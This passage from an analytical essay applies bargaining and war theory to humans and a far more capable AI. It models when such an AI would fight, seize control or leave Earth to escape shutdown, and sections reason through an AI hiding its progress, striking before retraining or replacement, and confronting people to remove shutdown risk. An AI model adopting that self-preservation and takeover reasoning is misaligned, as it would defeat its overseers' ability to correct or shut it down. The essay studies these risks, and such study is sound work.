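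Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of control that needs fewer people. The purchases also helped the suppliers develop. Within two years of a first contract in a place with high unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Spending on control therefore increased productive capability too, which weakens the idea that a government must choose between them.

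China still needed its workers throughout these years, so the study is evidence about the effects of cheaper force, not about what a government does when it stops needing people. In the earlier example, police became a better option than public services because force got cheaper.

### What can outlast dependence

Laws can protect those who have no economic use. Until the 1960s, Americans could freely shoot wild horses or sell them for pet food. Congress protected the animals in 1971, and by 2005 the government was spending $20 million a year to keep those it had removed from overcrowded land. The law had worked for over thirty years when Congress weakened it in December 2004. To save the cost of lifelong care, Congress allowed the government to sell, without restrictions, the horses that nobody would adopt.

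Retired people are better protected. Many do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because retired people vote and younger people expect to grow old themselves. This spending is good evidence that political rights can protect people who produce little, at least while the government still relies on other citizens to pay taxes and enforce the law.

The gains from AI may also be large enough to share easily. If output grew twentyfold, 5% of it would give everyone today's average income. This makes generosity easier, but it does not give a selfish ruler a reason to share. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but few can rise through their own work. They also worry that a country that taxes AI to support its people could fall behind one that does not.

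Slow adoption gives people more time. Regulation, unions, cautious managers and high costs can all delay automation, as Drago and Laine accept. Tractors took decades to replace horses, partly because farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco couldn't afford one. In 1956, four decades after horse numbers peaked, about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for some work, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days a year.

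The delay before machines can do people's jobs helps them most if they use it to secure votes, shares or legal rights. After that, a strike costs the employer very little. Norway, for example, had its democratic institutions in place before the oil money arrived.

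## Would a far more capable AI bargain with people or override them?

Rights that people secure before machines replace them are useful only if the stronger party keeps respecting them. That party could be a government, a company, or an AI that has its own goals and sees people only as a means or an obstacle. Even if such an AI could defeat people, it would have to consider whether a fight was worth the damage, or whether people would give it nearly as much without one.

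### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, since war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two parties can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

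The same reasoning applies to unequal parties. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, and the stronger side would win a fight with probability *p* but lose *c* by fighting, whether or not it wins. It can then expect *p* − *c* from a fight. It will accept any deal worth at least that much, so the weaker side can keep at most 1 − *p* + *c*.

| Stronger side's chance of winning, *p* | Its cost of fighting, *c* | Most the weaker side can keep |
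|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

If the stronger side is an AI, becoming better at force makes the deal worse for people, because the most they can keep falls from 0.2 to 0.02. But the AI would still lose 0.01 by fighting, so it does better with a deal.

The last row shows the effect of productive capability. Fearon measures the cost of fighting, *c*, relative to the prize. An AI that could produce a lot with the effort fighting would take, or that has little use for what people own, has a high *c* even if it is almost sure to win.

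These figures are upper limits, and people might get much less. In the second row, if people also had to give up 0.1 to fight, they would gain nothing on average by fighting, so an AI that could make a final offer could take everything. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between people and an AI that does not care about them. If the AI has strong bargaining power, people end up below the model's baseline even when the AI depends on them completely.

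Fearon's result assumes that the parties can divide the prize. Some disputes seem to leave nothing to divide, such as which prince should become king. Fearon replies that payments or lotteries can usually create a compromise, and mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Whether to shut down an AI also looks like a yes-or-no question, but people could offer to run it on fewer computers, or to store it and restart it later.

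Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might still fight. They may have private information that they can't credibly share, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Suppose an AI and people are in a dispute. The AI estimates that it has a 90% chance of winning a fight, people estimate that it has a 50% chance, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. The AI won't accept less than 80% of the stakes and people won't accept less than 40%. Those minimums add up to 120%, so no deal satisfies both.

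The AI could try to correct people's estimate by showing them what it can do, but this might weaken the AI. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904, when Russian leaders underrated the Japanese forces. Japan could not just say its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, if an AI proved that it could break into a power station, engineers would fix the flaw it had used.

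In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) expects such failures to be especially likely between people and AIs with broadly human abilities, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, researchers can't easily interpret how the systems work, and AIs and people analyse information differently.

Fearon also models a case where the stronger side makes a single demand without knowing how much a war would cost the other side. In the next table, people's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2, and the AI chooses the demand that gives it the most on average.

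| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Share the AI demands | Chance that people fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 5% |

Greater capability can first make war more likely and then make it rare, without making people any better off. As the AI loses less by fighting, it demands more and accepts a greater risk of war. Once it is almost certain to win, the risk falls because people nearly always give in and surrender everything.

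Fearon proves that in this game, letting the weaker side first say how willing it is to fight changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because that side would gain by sounding tougher than it is.

### When power is shifting

The other problem can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose the resources in dispute yield 1 unit of value a year and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the resources are worth 10 units in total. This year people have a 90% chance of defeating the AI, but from next year their chance will be only 10%.

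Fighting now is worth 9 to people, minus what they lose in the war. If they wait, the AI can offer them everything this year, which is worth 1. But from next year it has no reason to leave them more than they could get by fighting then, which is at most 1. Waiting is therefore worth less than 2, and people do better by fighting now even if they lose almost 8 of the 10 in the war.

The AI would like to prevent this by promising to be generous later, but people know it will have no reason to keep the promise. Even if they don't expect an attack, they may fear the peace they would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that a declining party may fight for this reason.

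People's incentive to attack depends heavily on how fast the AI gains power. If its chance of winning rose from 10% by only two percentage points a year, a war cost of 0.8 would be enough to keep people from attacking, because the AI could make up for their small loss of power each year with a concession that same year. A jump from 10% to 90% would be too large for any single year's concession to make up for.

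The AI can't rely on people's promises either. They may promise not to shut it down or retrain it, but they have the most reason to break that promise just before they lose the power to do either. An AI that expects this has reason to hide its progress or act first. It may also expect its developer to replace it with a better model, in which case its best chance to act is now. *Human-AI Mutualism* adds that people may not know how capable the AI has become, so rapid progress creates both of Fearon's problems at once.

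A large advantage from striking first can rule out a peaceful bargain. Suppose the AI would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% if people did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. Each side would then need at least 60% to stay peaceful, which adds up to 120%. Fearon compares parties in this position to gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings, which usually help people cooperate, don't help here because a party that trusts the other may not survive an attack to retaliate.

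This account has some historical support. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing army. But Fearon doubts that fear of a rising rival caused the war by itself, and notes that European leaders had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. An AI's abilities could change much faster than Russia's army did, so the years of peace before 1914 offer only limited reassurance.

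Fearon suggests that a rising party could give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. An AI might accept monitoring or a limit on its computing power, although this would leave it more exposed if people broke the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem between countries, where rivals might start a war to stop the United States from gaining too large a lead in AI. It suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications AI models follow. But rivals would need a way to check that this had been done, and training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intend.

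### The best peaceful alternative

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI would gain by seeking power against its developers' wishes. Like Thorstad, he thinks writers on AI risk, including himself in earlier work, have relied too much on the general point that power is useful. He instead compares the AI's best plan for taking power with its best peaceful plan.

In Carlsmith's framework, the comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the AI would gain, how much it dislikes the steps along the way, how bad failure would be and how good the peaceful plan is. This extends the earlier comparison, based on Tarsney's case of absolute power, between the chance of success and the value of peace. If success is worth *T*, failure *L* and the peaceful plan *N*, an attempt pays only when the chance of success is above

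(*N* − *L*) / (*T* − *L*).

The next table gives invented values. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What changes | Success, *T* | Failure, *L* | Peaceful plan, *N* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The peaceful plan improves | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| The AI dislikes the methods it would have to use | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 89% |
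| Failure becomes worse than just losing everything | 0.9 | −1 | 0.8 | 95% |

Developers could therefore make a takeover less attractive without giving an AI perfect values or making a takeover impossible. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies limit both by making it harder and by teaching children that it is wrong. A short time horizon can also make a takeover less attractive. If an AI cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, stealing extra computers may take too long to be useful.

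These protections weaken as the AI becomes more capable. If it is almost certain to succeed, the penalty for failure hardly matters. If it has many ways to take over, it can avoid those it dislikes, so an AI that will not lie might find a plan that requires no lies. When both conditions hold, the AI attempts a takeover whenever success is even slightly better than the peaceful plan. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic argument for AI takeover assumes an AI in this extreme position.

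Thorstad doubts that an AI would have so few scruples. He told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the power to carry one out.

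Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible that one AI could gain an overwhelming advantage if progress is very fast. But he points out that by the time such an AI first appeared, slightly weaker AIs would already have been improving computer security and looking for flaws in the controls on it. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader danger, in which people stay in charge only as long as many AIs choose not to seek power or fail when they try. If those AIs joined forces, or if each stopped following instructions, people could no longer rely on some AIs to protect them from others.

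### Contracts between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law to improve the peaceful plan. They consider AIs that are about as capable as people, within a wide margin, and whose goals differ from their owners'. The law treats such an AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will. This gives the AI reason to resist, and because the state would help the owner, the AI also has reason to disempower people in general.

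They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The threat of punishment doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

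A legal right not to be deleted might help. Suppose it guarantees the AI 1,500 when people exploit it, leaving them 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone for 3,000. But this works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack brings the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can prevent war. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will keep respecting a right that reduces their payoff so much.

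Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. No court could enforce a contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other, because the court might not survive a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains a payoff of 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

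Trade does not completely remove the danger, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to attack. Fearon thought small numbers of states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. Salib and Goldstein are less sure that people and AIs would manage it, and suggest that granting AIs rights would help show that people intend to cooperate.

The figure of 1,667 depends on the AI being patient. If the AI values each deal less than the one before, the total can reach 5,000 only when the reduction is smaller than about 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, that means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year. That seems possible for an AI with long-term plans, but it would also have to expect the trade to last.

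A more serious problem is that trade keeps adding to each side's total while the attacker's 5,000 stays fixed. A real winner could keep using what it captured, and if that brought it 4 per round, trade at 3 per round would never catch up. Armstrong's example is an extreme case, in which an AI could use a person's energy far better than the person could.

Compensating an AI with computing time raises another difficulty, because it can make the AI stronger. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Salib and Goldstein propose withdrawing rights from AIs that use their wealth to become more dangerous. That could work while people are strong enough to enforce it, but they might lose that ability if an AI's power rises rapidly.

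Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade. They think it would have to be extremely powerful, because it would need to win quickly and with little loss, before people could destroy what it wanted, as retreating armies burn their crops. They also expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile for a long time, though Grace concedes that AIs may eventually do everything people can.

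### A share of a much larger total

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that AI could increase total wealth so much that getting a larger share of it would matter much less. Suppose that an agent values resources according to their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same to it. Going from half of today's resources to all of them is one doubling. If the agent instead keeps its half while the total grows a millionfold, its resources double about 20 times, so it gains about 20 times as much value.

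This comparison favours peace only if fighting puts the growth at risk. An AI that was certain to win and could grow just as fast without people could gain both the 13.8 and the 0.69.

Suppose instead that an AI that fights and loses is left with half of today's resources, while a peaceful AI gets half of the millionfold larger total. If it values resources logarithmically, the AI should fight only if its chance of winning is above about 95%. This threshold rises with the potential growth, reaching about 98% if the total grew by a factor of a trillion.

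The argument fails for an AI whose goals are linear in resources, meaning that twice as much is always worth twice as much to it. One example is an AI that wants as many copies of something as possible. Such an AI values the second half of the universe as much as the first, so with the same choices, it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above about 50%, and further growth doesn't raise that threshold.

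Drexler's argument may therefore apply better to people than to some AIs. In the earlier example, people could keep at most 2% of what was in dispute. If the total grew a millionfold, that share would be 20,000 times everything in dispute today. Most people would gain little from a larger share, so they have good reason to accept a small one without a fight. But they would have to trust the AI to let them keep it.

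### Controlling people because they are a threat

An AI might want to control people even if it had no use for their work or resources. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe one kind of power as having plans that still work when something goes wrong. A traveller with money for a taxi has more of this power than one who will be stranded if the bus breaks down. An AI can often get it without controlling anyone, for example by keeping spare copies of itself. They also note that an AI without a body might want people around to trade with.

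But people might themselves be a risk to the AI, since they could shut it down or build a rival AI that would. Levinstein and Rushing think an AI might choose an aggressive plan if it saw either as a real threat to its survival. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, which is a personal estimate, not a calculation.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this motive. In the model, an AI under human control faces some chance of shutdown at every step, and it can remove that risk by confronting people, at a one-time loss. The next table applies this to an AI that gets a reward of 1 for each year of operation and values each year 99% as much as the one before, so operating forever is worth 100.

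| Chance of shutdown each year | Value of staying under human control | Most the AI would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 0.01 |

With a 1 in 100 chance of shutdown each year, the AI would give up almost half the value of its future to remove that risk, even if people owned nothing it wanted. An AI that counted each year for only 90% as much as the one before would give up only 0.8 of a year's value, because it would care little about distant losses.

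Higher productivity can strengthen an AI's motive to control people for its own safety. If the value of each year of operation doubles, the AI loses twice as much when people shut it down, so it would give up twice as much to prevent that. If confrontation uses up the AI's own working time, the value of that time doubles too, and the two effects cancel out. If the main loss is something else, such as damage to computers that it has to replace at a fixed price, a more productive AI has more reason to confront people. The opportunity cost of control therefore protects people less when the AI wants control for its own safety.

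Greater coercive capability also makes people both less dangerous to the AI and easier to remove. An AI that faces a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown would give up only about a few days of operation to end that risk. But controlling people might take a very capable AI even less than that. People could also become dangerous to it again as soon as they build another AI that is equally capable.

People can anticipate this. In Saklakov's model, if the AI would gain or break even by confronting people, the only equilibrium is conflict, in which people try to shut it down first and it fights back. If it would lose by confronting them, peace can last. People could make peace more likely by promising not to shut the AI down, but the ability to do so is their main protection if its goals turn out to be harmful.

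### Leaving Earth instead

An AI could also become safe from people by moving out of their reach. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that debates about AI takeover wrongly treat Earth as the only place worth having. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, and there is far more energy and material elsewhere. On Mars, they could find carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and the minerals for building factories.

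At first, such a colony would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools. An AI that attacked people at this stage would risk losing those supplies, so Potapov expects it to cooperate. As it built more factories in space, people would have less power to shut it down, so it would have less reason to fight them for its own safety. It would also need less from Earth.

This is a useful addition to Saklakov's model, in which the AI must either accept the risk of shutdown or confront people. But Potapov does not calculate how much more likely peace becomes. He thinks an independent industry in space might take several decades to a century to build. With a 1 in 100 chance of shutdown each year, an AI that waited 50 years would have about a 40% chance of being shut down before it was safe. If it could defeat people on Earth in a year, leaving might look like the riskier plan.

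Leaving also might not remove its reasons to control people. People on Earth could build a rival AI and send it after the first. An AI with linear goals would still have some use for Earth's matter and sunlight. Potapov accepts that independence would not make the AI benevolent. He thinks it would remove some causes of conflict, and that the AI's treatment of people would then depend on its values and on whether both sides could still benefit from cooperating.

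People would also have to let the AI go. While it depended on Earth, they could demand oversight in return for supplies, as Potapov suggests, but each shipment would bring it closer to independence. If they expected it to turn against them at that point, they would have reason to stop it while they still could. Potapov acknowledges that neither side may be able to make a convincing promise. The AI would have to prove that it would stay peaceful after people lost the power to punish it, and people that they would keep supplying an AI they might soon be unable to stop.
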